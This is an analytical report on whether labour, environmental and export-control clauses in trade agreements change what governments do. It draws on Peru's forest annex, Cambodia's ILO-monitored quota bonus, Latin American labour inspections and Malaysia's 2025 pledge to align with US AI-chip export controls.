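Peru made OSINFOR independent. According to USTR, the agency carried out more than 600 inspections covering 2 million hectares in 2014 alone, which led to thousands of decisions to impose sanctions. USTR credits the annex with this, though it has an interest in presenting its own agreement as a success.

Illegal timber still kept reaching the United States. In October 2015, US investigators refused entry to 1,770 tonnes of wood from the Amazon, according to Diaz Trade Law's account of an Associated Press investigation. The head of OSINFOR had helped the US investigators, and Peru's government removed him from his post a few months later.

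The United States made its first verification request in February 2016, about timber that Inversiones La Oroza had shipped to Houston in January 2015. Peruvian inspectors visited all twelve places the timber supposedly came from and found that significant portions of the shipment were illegal. In October 2017 the United States barred all timber from Oroza. It renewed the ban in 2020, and the ban was still in place in 2023.

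The ban may have had little direct effect on trade. Shipping records in Panjiva's *USTR Cuts Oroza’s Illicit Timber Exports, Indirect Shipments Must Be Tracked* show that Oroza stopped sending timber directly to the United States in August 2015, more than two years before the ban. In the three months before the ban, it shipped 512 tons to Mexico and the Dominican Republic, some of which may have been bound for US buyers. Closer scrutiny by US customs may have already driven Oroza out of the American market, but the company could still sell its wood elsewhere.

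A second request covered three shipments from 2017. Peru confirmed that timber from one exporter, WCA, was illegal but took no action against the company, according to FreightWaves' *CBP to block Peruvian firm’s timber exports*. The United States then barred WCA's timber for up to three years and later extended the ban until Peru could show that the company was complying with the law.

By then the deadline for Peru's reforms had long passed. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, said in *U.S. Government Confirms Challenges Remain for Peru to Ensure Legal Origin* that Peru had still not carried out several of its commitments, which the United States had already restated in 2012 and 2016.

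In December 2018 Peru also reversed one of its most important reforms by moving OSINFOR into the environment ministry, which ended its independence. The United States requested formal consultations in January 2019, and Peru restored OSINFOR's independence that April, without a panel or a penalty. The case was easy to argue because the annex required a separate agency and Peru clearly no longer had one.

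Backsliding is harder to challenge when the agreement addresses it less specifically. In January 2024 Peru's Congress relaxed the rules on clearing forest for farming, despite objections from environmental and indigenous groups. In September 2024 the United States asked Peru to verify five more timber shipments. USTR (2024) acknowledged improvements in some areas but said it still had serious concerns about illegal logging.

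That was only the third verification request in 15 years, whereas the United States opened 52 factory cases against Mexico in less than six years. Unions can prompt a factory case, but the United States decides for itself when to request verification under the forest annex.

### Citizen complaints in North America

NAFTA's environmental side agreement let any person or organisation in Canada, Mexico or the United States complain that a government was failing to enforce its environmental law. The complaint went to a permanent secretariat in Montreal, separate from the three governments. It could end in a factual record, a published account of what had happened that carried no penalty and no ruling on whether the government was at fault.

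The US–Peru agreement has a similar procedure, and its text shows how such a complaint proceeds:

1. The secretariat checks that the complaint identifies the law in question, includes enough evidence, and seems intended to promote enforcement and not to harass an industry.
2. It can then ask the accused government for a response, normally within 45 days. If a court or agency is already dealing with the same matter, the secretariat must stop.
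3. If it thinks the facts deserve a full account, it tells a council of senior officials from the member governments, which decides whether it should go ahead.
4. The secretariat gathers information from governments, experts and the public. Governments have 45 days to comment on the accuracy of its draft.
5. The secretariat publishes the final record if the council tells it to, and the council can recommend improvements.

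Under the US–Peru agreement, the secretariat prepares and publishes a record if one government instructs it to. The North American agreement required two of the three governments to agree, so the accused government could block a record only if another government also opposed it.

People filed roughly 100 complaints under the citizen procedure in NAFTA's environmental side agreement between 1995 and 2020, and about two dozen ended in a factual record. No labour complaint under NAFTA got that far. Governments could also take another government's persistent failure to enforce its environmental law to a panel that could impose a fine, but none ever did. The USMCA kept the citizen procedure.

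The best-known success concerns Metales y Derivados, an abandoned lead smelter in Tijuana whose American owner had left thousands of tonnes of toxic waste near a residential area. Residents and a Californian environmental group complained in 1998. The factual record of 2002 confirmed that the site was dangerous and that nobody had cleaned it up. The Mexican authorities agreed on a clean-up with the residents in 2004 and completed it several years later.

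The record gave the residents an official account of the danger that the government could not easily dismiss. But the residents also campaigned for years, and the side agreement did not require Mexico to act once the secretariat had published its findings. A factual record is therefore likely to achieve most where local people can keep up the pressure. It may achieve little where a government does not mind bad publicity or the damage is already permanent.

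### Comparison with the labour results

Studies find that both environmental and labour clauses can change national law. Neither the new pesticide regulations nor the improved labour codes, however, are evidence of how farmers or employers behave. Forest clauses seem to have changed practice as well, whereas studies of labour rights in practice mostly find no significant effect.

Part of that contrast may come from the measurements, because satellites can detect a few extra fields, while labour scores are much coarser. The research questions also differ. Abman and colleagues tested whether a clause prevents harm that the trade agreement would otherwise cause, whereas most labour studies look for an improvement in workers' rights. On the labour side, Bellakhal and colleagues came closest to this approach when they studied informal work, another harm that trade agreements seem to cause.

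Peru's forest annex and the factory mechanism with Mexico both put pressure on named companies. A factory that supplies American customers cannot easily find new ones, so the threat of losing access to the US market can get workers their jobs back. Timber is easier to redirect. Barring one exporter keeps its wood out of the United States, but the trees have already been cut, and the exporter can send its next shipment to another country or ship it under another company's name.

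## Under what conditions does a clause change what a government does?

Strict wording alone does not explain why some governments act on a clause and others ignore it. In *Trade agreements and labour standards clauses*, Giumelli and van Roozendaal (2017) studied 13 agreements between the US and 19 countries and concluded that the agreements were not decisive in improving labour standards. Their method, qualitative comparative analysis, looks for combinations of features shared by cases with the same outcome. According to Miravet and Martinez-Zarzoso, those features included the reforms a partner had to make before ratification, the strength of the threatened sanctions, and the money the partner received to help it comply.

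With only 19 countries, this method is better at finding a combination that nearly always works than at detecting something that helps a little. Other research suggests six conditions that may improve the odds:

- leverage before ratification
- a duty specific enough to check
- a monitor with money and access
- someone at home who gains from compliance and can complain
- a partner whose market matters
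- a reward or penalty that falls on a party able to comply

The 1999 textile agreement between the United States and Cambodia met most of these conditions. It also offered a reward for good working conditions, whereas the US agreements with Peru and Mexico threaten penalties for violations.

### Cambodia's garment quotas

For about 40 years, rich countries used quotas to limit how much clothing each poorer country could sell them. Cambodia had no quota when its clothing exports grew from almost nothing in 1994 to nearly $500 million in 1998. American textile companies then asked for limits, and American labour groups petitioned their government about abuses in Cambodian factories. The US and Cambodia dealt with both demands in one agreement, which set quotas from 1999 to 2001 for Cambodia's 12 largest categories of clothing exports. *Combining Global and Local Forces* (Polaski, 2005) gives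 a detailed account, but it is not neutral, because Polaski led the US side in some of the later talks.

According to the Lawyers Committee for Human Rights (2001), the agreement promised to raise Cambodia's quota by up to 14 per cent a year if working conditions in its factories came to "substantially comply" with Cambodian labour law and core international standards. The governments had to consult at least twice a year, as Raghavan explains, and the United States then decided whether Cambodia had earned the bonus. The United States could refuse the bonus without going to a panel, and a refusal took away nothing Cambodia already had.

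The United States granted Cambodia a quota bonus of 9 per cent for each of the first three years, 2000 to 2002, or 90,000 extra shirts on a quota of one million. It held back the rest of the 2002 bonus because of concerns about union rights and labour law enforcement, according to The Cambodia Daily's *US Renews Cambodian Textile Pact With Cambodia*. USTR announced that the two governments had also extended the agreement to 2004 and raised the maximum bonus to 18 per cent. Cambodia received 12 per cent for 2003 and the full 18 per cent for 2004.

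Polaski estimates that the 2002 bonus added $56.4 million in exports and about 13,000 jobs. Her estimate is somewhat too high because she takes 9 per cent of an export total that already includes the bonus.

To decide on the bonus, the United States needed to know what was happening in the factories, and Cambodia's own inspectors could not tell it reliably. Civil servants earned about $28 a month, when the minimum wage in the garment factories was $45, and inspectors commonly took bribes. The two governments turned to the ILO, which had never inspected workplaces before. Its system worked like this:

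1. Eight monitors, whom the ILO hired locally and paid well by Cambodian standards, visited a group of factories and checked each one against a list of 156 items.
2. Each factory received its own report. The ILO published the combined results without naming anyone.
3. The factories had several months to correct the problems before the monitors came back.
4. The ILO then published a second report that named each factory and listed what it had and had not fixed.

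The first three years cost $1.4 million, or about $2,300 per factory per year, while private inspections in the region could cost as much as $10,000 per factory. The United States later added $675,000.

The design's one serious flaw was that the bonus went to the whole country even though each factory could choose whether to take part. A factory could stay out, avoid the cost of improvements, and still export more because of its competitors' efforts. In March 2001 the Cambodian government fixed this by giving US export quota only to factories that accepted monitoring.

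Polaski's figures cover 121 factories that the monitors had visited twice by mid-2004. About 69 per cent of them had acted on at least a third of the ILO's suggestions, counting those still in progress. The results varied by subject:

| Subject | No problem at first visit | Fixed everything | Fixed some problems | Fixed nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wages | 8 | 27 | 79 | 7 |
| Working hours | 21 | 31 | 26 | 43 |
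| Safety and health | 0 | 0 | 117 | 4 |
| Union rights | 2 | 22 | 67 | 30 |

These are changes in practice, which cross-country studies of labour clauses have rarely found. Factories were more willing to pay workers correctly than to cut overtime or respect unions. Polaski's study has no comparison group, however, so some factories might have improved anyway. The ILO also started too late to inform the bonuses for 2000 and 2001, so the United States granted them to Cambodia without any ILO findings on its factories.

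Polaski argues that good working conditions attracted buyers even where no bonus was at stake. Between 1999 and 2002, clothing exports to the United States grew by 45 per cent for products under quota and quadrupled, from $83 million to $334 million, for products outside it. Buyers may well have valued the inspections, but a quota on some products also pushes factories towards the others. She overstates the shift too, writing that clothing outside the quota made up 53 per cent of exports by 2002 when her own dollar figures give 35 per cent.

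The inspections continued after the worldwide quota system ended on 1 January 2005 and the United States could no longer offer extra quota. Cambodia's government and manufacturers had already asked the ILO to stay, because they believed that clothing brands would take notice of its reports. They had some evidence for this, since Nike had left Cambodia after a BBC programme about child labour and returned after the ILO's first report. The inspection programme became Better Factories Cambodia, funded by the government, the industry and foreign donors.

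Employment in the factories had grown from about 80,000 in 1998 to 220,000 at the end of 2004. The Carnegie Endowment (2006), where Polaski worked, reported that working conditions, exports and jobs were still benefiting. The quotas had ended little more than a year earlier, so it was too soon to know whether concern for reputation could permanently replace the bonus.

### Leverage before ratification

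Cambodia could earn or lose a bonus every year, but most trade agreements deliver their main reward once, when they take effect. A partner therefore has its strongest reason to reform just before then. Afterwards, as Polaski points out, taking benefits away would disrupt existing trade, and governments tend to save that threat for the worst abuses.

Miravet and Martinez-Zarzoso report that Kim (2012) studied US trade partners between 1982 and 2005 and found that they were more likely to strengthen labour protection before ratifying an agreement than after it took effect. The US Trade Act of 2002 made labour rights an explicit condition for an agreement. Kim's data end a year after Chile's agreement took effect, so they contain little evidence of how the newer agreements worked later on.

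Postnikov and Bastiaens (2014) found the opposite timing for the EU, with labour standards more likely to improve after a country had signed an agreement with it. They followed the EU's trade partners from 1980 to 2010 and used an ordered probit model to estimate how likely a country was to be at each step of a ranked scale of labour standards. They attribute the improvement to the EU's reliance on cooperation and support for institutions.

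Both findings can be true because the United States and the EU press for reform at different times. The United States often demands reforms before Congress votes on an agreement, when the partner has most to lose. The EU relies on committees, advisory groups and training, which mostly begin once an agreement is in place. Harrison and colleagues argue that debates about sanctions have distracted people from this difference. A partner that has already made reforms to satisfy the United States also has less left to improve, so slow progress after a US agreement does not prove that the clause failed.

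Some reforms credited to the EU's agreements may have been prompted by agreements with other countries. Chile signed with the EU in 2002 and with the United States later in 2003, so a reform in early 2003 would have come after the first signing and before the second, and either agreement could have prompted it. Ebert (2016), in *Labour provisions in EU trade agreements*, judges that the EU's clauses have been of limited use for enforcing labour standards, though he thinks they could help channel training and other support.

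Colombia is a good example of American leverage. It signed a trade agreement with the United States in 2006, but the Obama administration refused to submit it to Congress until Colombia had acted on a plan of more than 25 measures, with target dates between April and December 2011. Colombia hired many labour inspectors that year.

### Inspectors in Latin America

*U.S. Free Trade Agreements and Enforcement of Labor Law in Latin America* (Dewan and Ronconi, 2018) tested whether that kind of change was typical. The study covered 25 countries from 2000 to 2012, and ten of them signed an agreement with the United States in those years. Like Bazillier and Rana, Dewan and Ronconi used a difference-in-difference method.

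In the working paper version, Dewan and Ronconi (2014) estimate that signing led to about 20 per cent more labour inspectors and 60 per cent more inspections. The inspections estimate is less certain because it is significant only at the 10 per cent level once they control for economic and political differences, and they have inspection data for only 188 of the 325 country-years.

Governments seem to have hired more inspectors before signing and carried out more inspections afterwards. Relative to countries that did not sign, the number of inspectors three years before signature was 75 per cent of its level in the year of signature. It was 87 per cent one year before and 107 per cent three years after. Inspections barely changed before signature, then rose by about a third within three years.

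The early hiring fits Kim's finding, but it could also mean that these countries were already on a different path and the agreements deserve less credit. The later rise in inspections doesn't contradict Kim either, since signature can come years before ratification. The United States could still hold up its agreement with Colombia five years after signing it.

The averages combine very different national results. Between the early 2000s and 2009–2012, El Salvador gained more than 50 inspectors per million workers, while Guatemala lost about 16. In Costa Rica, the Dominican Republic, Honduras and Nicaragua, the workforce grew faster than the number of inspectors. All six had signed the same agreement, with the same labour chapter, and had joined a reform programme that grew out of the debate in Washington over that agreement. Guatemala's result therefore shows that leverage before ratification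 is not always enough, and the wording of the clause cannot explain why El Salvador did so much better.

### A duty specific enough to check

A government has less room to argue about what a duty means when the duty names an action and a date, because both sides can see whether the government has done it. At their twice-yearly meetings, the United States and Cambodia agreed on goals that Cambodia could reach within six to twelve months. Some were new regulations that Cambodia's labour law needed to work, such as rules on how a union proves that it represents a factory's workers. The United States sometimes made the bonus depend on progress on these. Peru's quick reversal over the independence of its forest agency also followed from a duty that left little to argue about.

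However, making a clause more precise doesn't always help. One example is the trade condition that defeated the US case against Guatemala. *Trade and labour linkages and the US–Guatemala panel report* (2021) points out that the EU has put the same condition into its recent agreements.

The cross-country evidence is also discouraging. Francois and colleagues included precise wording in their test of an enforceable labour clause and found no change in labour performance. But a promise to enforce labour law effectively may be precise enough for a panel to rule on and still be hard for an outsider to check. The duties that worked in Cambodia and Peru were much narrower.

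### A monitor with money and access

To check whether rights are respected in practice, a monitoring programme needs permission to enter factories, enough staff for repeat visits, and salaries high enough to make bribes less tempting. Cambodia's programme had all three, and its monitors spoke Khmer and could meet workers away from the factory.

Money also seems to have mattered in Latin America. Some countries hired more inspectors, but most of the growth in inspections came from more visits per inspector, which rose by almost 50 per cent in countries that signed. Dewan and Ronconi cite case studies that credit bigger budgets, vehicles, computers, training and an end to political appointments. The US Department of Labor paid for some of this in Central America and the Dominican Republic, through a programme that cost $13.4 million between 2003 and 2008. Bazillier and Rana's finding that institutions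 for cooperation reduce violations is consistent with this.

Dewan and Ronconi did not measure whether employers then obeyed the law. Even in Cambodia, where the monitoring was thorough, 43 of the 121 factories fixed none of the problems with working hours. Factories with tight delivery dates may find it cheaper to be named in a report than to give up overtime.

Monitoring matters less when the problem is in a country's statutes, as it was in the EU's case against South Korea.

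### Someone at home who gains and can complain

Workers know what happens on a particular shift, which foreign officials seldom do. If workers can complain safely and gain something when a complaint succeeds, they provide evidence that an inspector might miss and keep up the pressure after foreign attention has faded. Many of Mexico's factory cases began with such complaints. *Workers’ Empowerment as U.S. Trade Policy* (LeClercq, 2026) draws on a study of Mexico's car industry to argue that US trade policy should make workers abroad strong enough to win better pay and conditions themselves.

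Cambodia's 1997 labour law provided for an arbitration council to settle workplace disputes, but the government had not issued the regulation needed to create one. It issued the regulation with help from the ILO, while the United States was pressing it to fill gaps in the law. In its first ten months, the council heard 28 cases and resolved 85 per cent of them.

Employers can gain too. A factory owner who has already paid for improvements wants competitors to do the same and buyers to know about the improvements. Social Europe's *Are social clauses really just hidden protectionism?* suggests that clauses based on cooperation may increase demand for a country's exports by credibly signalling that the goods were not made in sweatshops. Cambodia's manufacturers acted on a similar belief when they helped pay for monitoring after the quotas ended.

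The Guatemalan case shows the limits of complaints, since unions there waited nine years for a ruling that went in the government's favour. Complainants need a procedure that can act on their reports before the dismissed workers give up and find other jobs.

### A partner whose market matters

A government has little reason to upset employers at home to keep access to a market its exporters hardly use. But in the early 2000s, garments made up about 80 per cent of Cambodia's exports, and the United States could decide how many it let in.

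A clause's effect depends on the trade that the partner can withhold. The United States suspended trade preferences for Bangladesh in 2013 after a series of factory disasters, but those preferences did not cover clothing, Bangladesh's main export. Most exporters therefore lost nothing directly.

Mexico under NAFTA is the clearest case of access to a vital market having little effect. The United States was by far Mexico's largest customer, yet Dewan and Ronconi found no visible improvement in enforcement. Federal inspections per worker fell slightly after 1994, about as much as in Brazil, which had no such agreement. In Chile they rose substantially in the same decade, before it had an agreement with the United States. Fines in Mexico did increase, but from only two per million workers. These figures are rough because they leave out inspections by Mexican states.

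Dewan and Ronconi suspect that NAFTA's weaker wording was partly to blame, but think the later increase in US pressure and spending probably mattered more. A large market gives a government the means to press its partner, but the government still has to use them.

### A reward or penalty that reaches the right party

Governments sign trade agreements, but employers are usually the ones who break labour standards. A single factory cannot escape a tariff on all of its country's clothing by improving its labour practices, and fining a government may achieve nothing if it cannot afford inspectors.

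Under Cambodia's original scheme, factories with poor working conditions shared the reward. After the 2001 rule, a factory that refused monitoring lost its access to quota. The size of the national bonus still depended on all the factories, but Polaski thinks this helped by giving them a reason to put pressure on one another. Mexico's factory mechanism ties the penalty much more closely to a factory's own conduct by acting against a single plant. But even a well-aimed penalty can fail if the target can sell elsewhere, as Peru's barred timber exporter did.

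Polaski argues that rewards also work better than penalties because a government has to improve first and can earn more by improving again the next year. This argument is persuasive for problems that take years to solve. But a partner can only offer a reward if it still has a barrier to lower, and most trade agreements remove the main tariffs at the start or on a fixed schedule. The government seeking the reward might also delay easy reforms to have improvements left for the next round. Cambodia's bonuses rose over time, which doesn't suggest that it delayed reforms, but five years is a short trial.

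### Applying the conditions to a clause

The conditions depend on one another. A complaint achieves little if nobody can check it, and a monitor's report has little effect unless someone stands to lose something because of it. The table is therefore more useful for finding a clause's weak points than for scoring it.

None of the six conditions has strong evidence behind it. In the last column, "moderate" means individual cases and comparisons between countries both support the condition, "limited" means the support comes mainly from a few cases, and "weak" means the cases conflict and no good comparison exists.

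| Condition | What to ask about the clause | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Leverage before ratification | Does the partner have to act before it gets the benefit, or earn the benefit again each year? | Moderate |
| A duty specific enough to check | Could an outsider tell by a given date whether the government has complied? | Limited |
| A monitor with money and access | Who can go and look, who pays them, and can they publish what they find? | Moderate, mainly for rights in practice |
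| Someone at home who gains and can complain | Who in the partner country wants compliance, and how quickly can a complaint lead to action? | Limited |
| A partner whose market matters | How much trade could the other side really withhold, and has it shown that it would? | Weak |
| A reward or penalty that reaches the right party | Does it fall on whoever can fix the problem, and can they avoid it by selling elsewhere? | Limited |

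## Do export-control commitments in trade deals hold?

The United States has begun to write its export controls into trade deals, and in October 2025 Malaysia promised to align with all of them. Malaysia had a stronger incentive to keep this promise than countries have to keep most labour clauses, because it could not easily replace the American market. But the agreement never entered into force, so nobody knows how well the clause would have worked. Malaysia did tighten its controls on AI chips, once before it signed and again after a new US rule in November 2026, but both times it had reasons other than the clause.

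### What Malaysia promised

Malaysia was among the first countries to sign a reciprocal trade agreement with the United States. These deals grew out of the tariffs that President Trump announced in April 2025. The United States set its tariff on most Malaysian goods at 19 per cent and exempted 1,711 products. Malaysia's Ministry of Investment, Trade and Industry (MITI) wrote in *Frequently Asked Questions About the Malaysia–USA’s Agreement on Reciprocal Trade* (2025), which it published to answer critics, that the rate would have been 24 per cent or more without a deal.

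The agreement that limits Malaysia's access to source code also contains a promise on export controls, in Article 5.2. Under the first paragraph of that article in The White House's *Agreement Between the United States of America and Malaysia on Reciprocal Trade* (2025), Malaysia "shall":

- cooperate with the United States to regulate trade in sensitive technology through existing multilateral regimes
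- "align with all unilateral export controls in force by the United States"
- ensure that Malaysian companies "do not backfill or undermine these controls"

A unilateral control is one that the United States adopted alone, as it did with most of its restrictions on AI chips. To backfill is to supply what American companies may no longer sell. If Washington stops an American firm from selling a chip-testing machine to a Chinese buyer, a Malaysian firm would backfill by selling that buyer a similar machine. A trader who resold American chips to the same buyer would instead undermine a control. The ban on backfilling is the more ambitious promise, since the Malaysian machine might contain nothing American and so fall outside US law.

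The other paragraphs commit Malaysia to less. It agrees to cooperate "with a view to restricting" its nationals' dealings with companies and people on US blacklists, and to "explore" a way of screening foreign investment for security risks. In return, the United States "may" take Malaysia's cooperation into account when administering its own export controls.

Two phrases about Malaysian law soften these duties to different degrees. Malaysia must align "through its domestic regulatory process", which governs how it acts but does not let it decline to act. Its cooperation on blacklists, however, need only be consistent with "applicable requirements of domestic laws and regulations". If Malaysian law gave officials no power to stop a deal with a blacklisted company, Malaysia could allow the deal without breaking its promise.

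It is also unclear which controls Malaysia has to match. The words "in force" could mean in force on the day of signature or at any later time. Another article, on border measures, covers measures that the United States "may adopt in the future", so Malaysia could argue that the drafters would have used similar words here if they had meant to include future controls. The United States could reply that the commitment would soon be useless if it covered only the controls in force in October 2025.

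The difference mattered within three months, when the United States relaxed its policy on selling certain chips to China in January 2026. JD Supra describes the change as a move from presumed denial to case-by-case review. It covers chips with a total processing performance (TPP, a measure of computing power) below 21,000 and memory bandwidth under 6,500 gigabytes per second, such as Nvidia's H200, according to Willkie Farr & Gallagher's *BIS Paves the Way for Chip Exports to China* (2026). If Malaysia has to follow current US rules, its duty became looser that month. An alignment clause therefore sets no fixed level of protection, and a partner that wanted strict controls for safety reasons could not rely on it to maintain them.

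### What would follow a breach

The agreement provides no panel or arbitrator. If it were in force and Malaysia let a trader send restricted servers on to China, the United States would decide for itself under Article 7.4 whether Malaysia had complied. It would have to seek consultations first, but only "when practicable". It could then "take action in accordance with applicable domestic law", for example by raising tariffs. Unlike WTO rules, the article does not tie the size of the penalty to the harm. Either government could also end the whole agreement on 180 days' notice.

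Article 5.2 would be binding once the agreement took effect, and Malaysia could lose its tariff benefits if it breached the article, but no panel could rule on a breach. The article therefore does not fit any of the four grades of clause. The arrangement resembles Cambodia's quota bonus, but it has no independent monitor like the ILO.

The United States also kept the right to raise tariffs even if Malaysia complies. Under the same article, the agreement does not prevent either side from imposing additional tariffs to remedy unfair trade practices, respond to import surges, protect its economic or national security, or "for other similar reasons". This weakens Malaysia's incentive to comply, because it could keep every commitment and still lose the 19 per cent rate.

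Malaysia formally has the same powers, but it has more to lose from using them. According to MITI, two-way trade was RM325 billion in 2024, including RM198.65 billion in Malaysian exports. Malaysia kept its existing WTO rights and could challenge a US tariff there, but the United States could block an unfavourable ruling by appealing to the WTO's Appellate Body, which has no members to hear the case.

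### The sovereignty dispute

Opposition politicians in Malaysia attacked the agreement within days of its signature, mainly over Article 5.1. If the United States restricts imports of goods or services from another country on economic or national security grounds and notifies Malaysia, Malaysia must adopt a measure "with equivalent restrictive effect" or agree on a timetable for one. Azmin Ali, a former trade minister, argued that this undermined Malaysia's sovereignty. Other critics called the deal an "act of surrender", and The Nation Thailand's *Malaysia defends US trade pact dubbed ‘act of surrender’ amid sovereignty concerns* reports that politicians on both sides worried about Malaysia's long-standing neutrality. The Islamist party PAS, the largest single party in parliament, considered going to court, according to the Lowy Institute.

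Tengku Zafrul Aziz, then trade minister, replied that Malaysia did not have to copy American duties or import bans, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Malaysia not obligated to adopt US trade restrictions, says Miti* (2025). His ministry said Malaysia had to act only where the two countries shared a security or economic concern, and then under Malaysian law and after discussion. On export controls, it said that Article 5.2 "merely" provides for cooperation on sensitive goods, and that Malaysia already had a law for this purpose, the Strategic Trade Act 2010.

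The government's reading of Article 5.1 has some support in the text, which refers to "a shared economic or national security concern". But the text also lets the United States decide whether a measure is relevant to American security, and does not specify who decides whether Malaysia shares the concern. The critics have the better argument on Article 5.2. In its answer, the ministry did not address the promise to align with all US controls, which goes well beyond cooperation.

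The Attorney-General's Chambers also gave an assurance that the two sides would consult in good faith before either could take action, one of several safeguards reported in Free Malaysia Today's *Malaysia’s sovereignty protected, AGC says on US trade deal* (2025). The words "when practicable" weaken this assurance.

Still, the government was right that no outside body could order Malaysia to change its law. Pressure to change it would come from tariffs, which Malaysia faced with or without an agreement. Tengku Zafrul told parliament that the government had no choice but to negotiate and that the deal was the best possible outcome.

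The dispute also shows how little domestic support the clause had. Malaysian companies that sell chips or rent out computing power would lose from stricter enforcement, unlike the Mexican workers who file labour complaints. A minister who has assured voters that a clause changes very little will also find it awkward to enforce it strictly.

### Thailand's softer wording

Thailand's framework with the United States, agreed in the same month as the Malaysian deal, used milder language. The White House's *Joint Statement on a Framework for a United States-Thailand Agreement* (2025) lists export controls alongside investment security and duty evasion, and USTR's *Fact Sheet* describes the two governments as "cooperating on export controls". Thailand could honour this promise by holding meetings and sharing information. If the final agreement keeps this wording and has no dispute panel, its export-control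 provision will be a cooperative clause.

That agreement did not yet exist in November 2026, so Thailand had no treaty duty to match American controls. On 17 November, Trump and Thailand's prime minister, Anutin Charnvirakul, met in Manila and signed the *Joint Statement on an Agreement* (White House, 2026), which declared the negotiations substantially complete. CNA's *Thailand to seek US tariff cut after reaching key terms* reports that lawyers expected to need another two months, after which the text would go to the cabinet, a public consultation and parliament.

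Thailand nevertheless faced the same chip restrictions as Malaysia. The United States had announced new licence requirements for both countries the day before the Manila signing. Thailand's commerce ministry said it would work to prevent circumvention.

### From signature to "null and void"

Under Article 7.2, the agreement would take effect 60 days after Malaysia and the United States notified each other in writing that they had completed their legal procedures, unless they chose another date. In February 2026 they had not yet exchanged these notices (Bernama, *ART Will Only Come Into Force After Malaysia, US Exchange Notices*, 2026).

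On 20 February 2026 the US Supreme Court struck down the tariffs that had led Malaysia to negotiate. In *Learning Resources v. Trump*, it ruled 6–3 that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, a 1977 law, does not let a president impose tariffs (Hickey 2026, *Supreme Court Rules Against Trump’s Emergency Power Tariffs*). The ruling covered the 10 per cent tariff that Trump had placed on imports from all trading partners and the higher rates on Canada, Mexico and China, according to ASIL.

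Trump then used another law, Section 122 of the Trade Act of 1974, to impose a 10 per cent tariff for 150 days. For the moment, Malaysia was better off than under its deal, which set a 19 per cent tariff. On 15 March its new trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, declared the agreement "null and void". Two days later he said Washington had sent no official notice of the deal's status, according to The Star's *Johari* (2026). The Nation Thailand's *Malaysia says US trade pact no longer applies after tariff ruling* (2026) concluded that the legal position had become less clear, and that the two governments might still settle it in further talks.

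Stock, in *Malaysia and the United States*, calls Malaysia the first country in the region to formally walk away from such a deal and confirms that Malaysia never ratified it. "Formally" is too strong, because both governments continued to invoke the agreement when it suited them. The ruling had cancelled one set of tariffs, but the United States could replace them.

On 24 July 2026 the United States imposed tariffs of 10 or 12.5 per cent on 60 economies that it said did too little to keep out goods made with forced labour. It did so under Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which allows tariffs against foreign practices that the US Trade Representative has investigated and found unreasonable. Malaysia, Cambodia and Indonesia got the lower rate. Thailand got the higher one because it had neither an import ban nor a qualifying commitment in a reciprocal trade agreement, according to The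 Thaiger's *Bangkok, Washington agree broad terms of trade pact*.

Malaysia had promised such a ban within two years of the agreement's entry into force, but the agreement had not been ratified, so the two-year period had not begun. Even so, the promise seems to have earned Malaysia 2.5 percentage points. That is the clearest benefit Malaysia has received for its commitments, but it came from the labour article, not the one on export controls.

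On 25 November USTR proposed a second set of tariffs, over excess manufacturing capacity. Kelley Drye's *USTR Proposes Section 301 Overcapacity Tariffs On 14 Of 16 Economies Investigated* (2026) and National Law Review's *Tariff-ied!* (2026) set out the rates, some of which depend on what the trading partner does next.

| Partner | Deal with the United States | Proposed rate | Alternative rate |
|---|---|---|---|
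| Malaysia | Signed October 2025 | 18% | 25% if talks and commitments prove unsatisfactory |
| Indonesia | Signed February 2026 | 18% | 25% on the same condition |
| Bangladesh | Signed February 2026 | 18% | 20% on the same condition |
| Thailand | Main terms agreed, no final text | 18% | 25% on the same condition |
| India | Framework only | 25% | 17% if the two sides reach a deal |
| Vietnam | Still negotiating | 35% | None |

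Partners with some kind of deal face lower rates, but ratification seems to make no difference. Malaysia, which signed more than a year earlier, faces the same rates as Thailand, which has no final text. The comparison is imperfect, since countries differ in other ways. For instance, USTR found that Vietnam encouraged or failed to stop the rerouting of other countries' goods, which may help explain its rate.

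Johari, who had called the deal void in March, now relied on it. Malaysiakini's *'You promised us 19pct'* quotes him as saying, "You (US) promised us a 19 percent tariff rate". The lower proposal would keep that promise, because it counts the existing forced-labour tariff towards the total and so Malaysia would pay 18 per cent. The alternative rate of 28 per cent would break the promise, and the agreement provides no panel to which Malaysia could complain. Malaysia has until the first quarter of 2027 to make its case to the US government, which will set the rate.

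### What did the clause itself cause?

Malaysia took its most direct action on AI chips three months before it signed the trade deal. On 14 July 2025, MITI began to require a permit for every export, transshipment or transit of high-performance AI chips of American origin. The chips were not on Malaysia's list of controlled items, according to MITI's *Export, Transshipment and Transit of High-Performance AI Chips of US Origin* (2025), so the ministry relied on a catch-all provision of the Strategic Trade Act. The provision requires companies to give at least 30 days' notice before they ship an unlisted item that they know or suspect will be misused.

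The rule's timing resembles that of labour reforms that governments made to win an agreement with the United States. Malaysia may have wanted to show goodwill in the tariff talks, although MITI's announcement did not mention them. MITI said the rule would close gaps while officials considered adding the chips to the controlled list. It also urged companies to respect their international obligations to avoid secondary sanctions (penalties on outsiders who deal with a sanctioned party). Malaysia had reason to fear American action against its companies whether or not it signed a trade deal.

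Malaysia acted again in November 2026, within days of a new US chip rule and the blacklisting of several companies in the region. It asked Washington to clarify the rule and planned to notify 117 approved data-centre projects of the requirements, according to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026). It also decided to review past chip shipments with the help of customs officers, as Alhadjri and Zain reported in *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, says deputy minister* (2026).

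Malaysia's second finance minister, Amir Hamzah Azizan, said the country would comply with the rules and the government was "just tightening up controls". The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls* also reports that Malaysia pledged to tell data-centre operators not to host or serve the blacklisted companies. The paragraph on blacklists in Article 5.2 calls for much the same thing. But the agreement was not in force, and the blacklisting gave Malaysia a more immediate reason to act.

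The clause did not give Malaysia easier access to chips either. Thirteen months after the two governments signed, the United States named Malaysia one of five countries with "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". This broke no promise, because under the agreement the United States "may" reward cooperation but does not have to. The United Arab Emirates got better terms through a change in US regulations, which created a presumption of approval for licence applications there.

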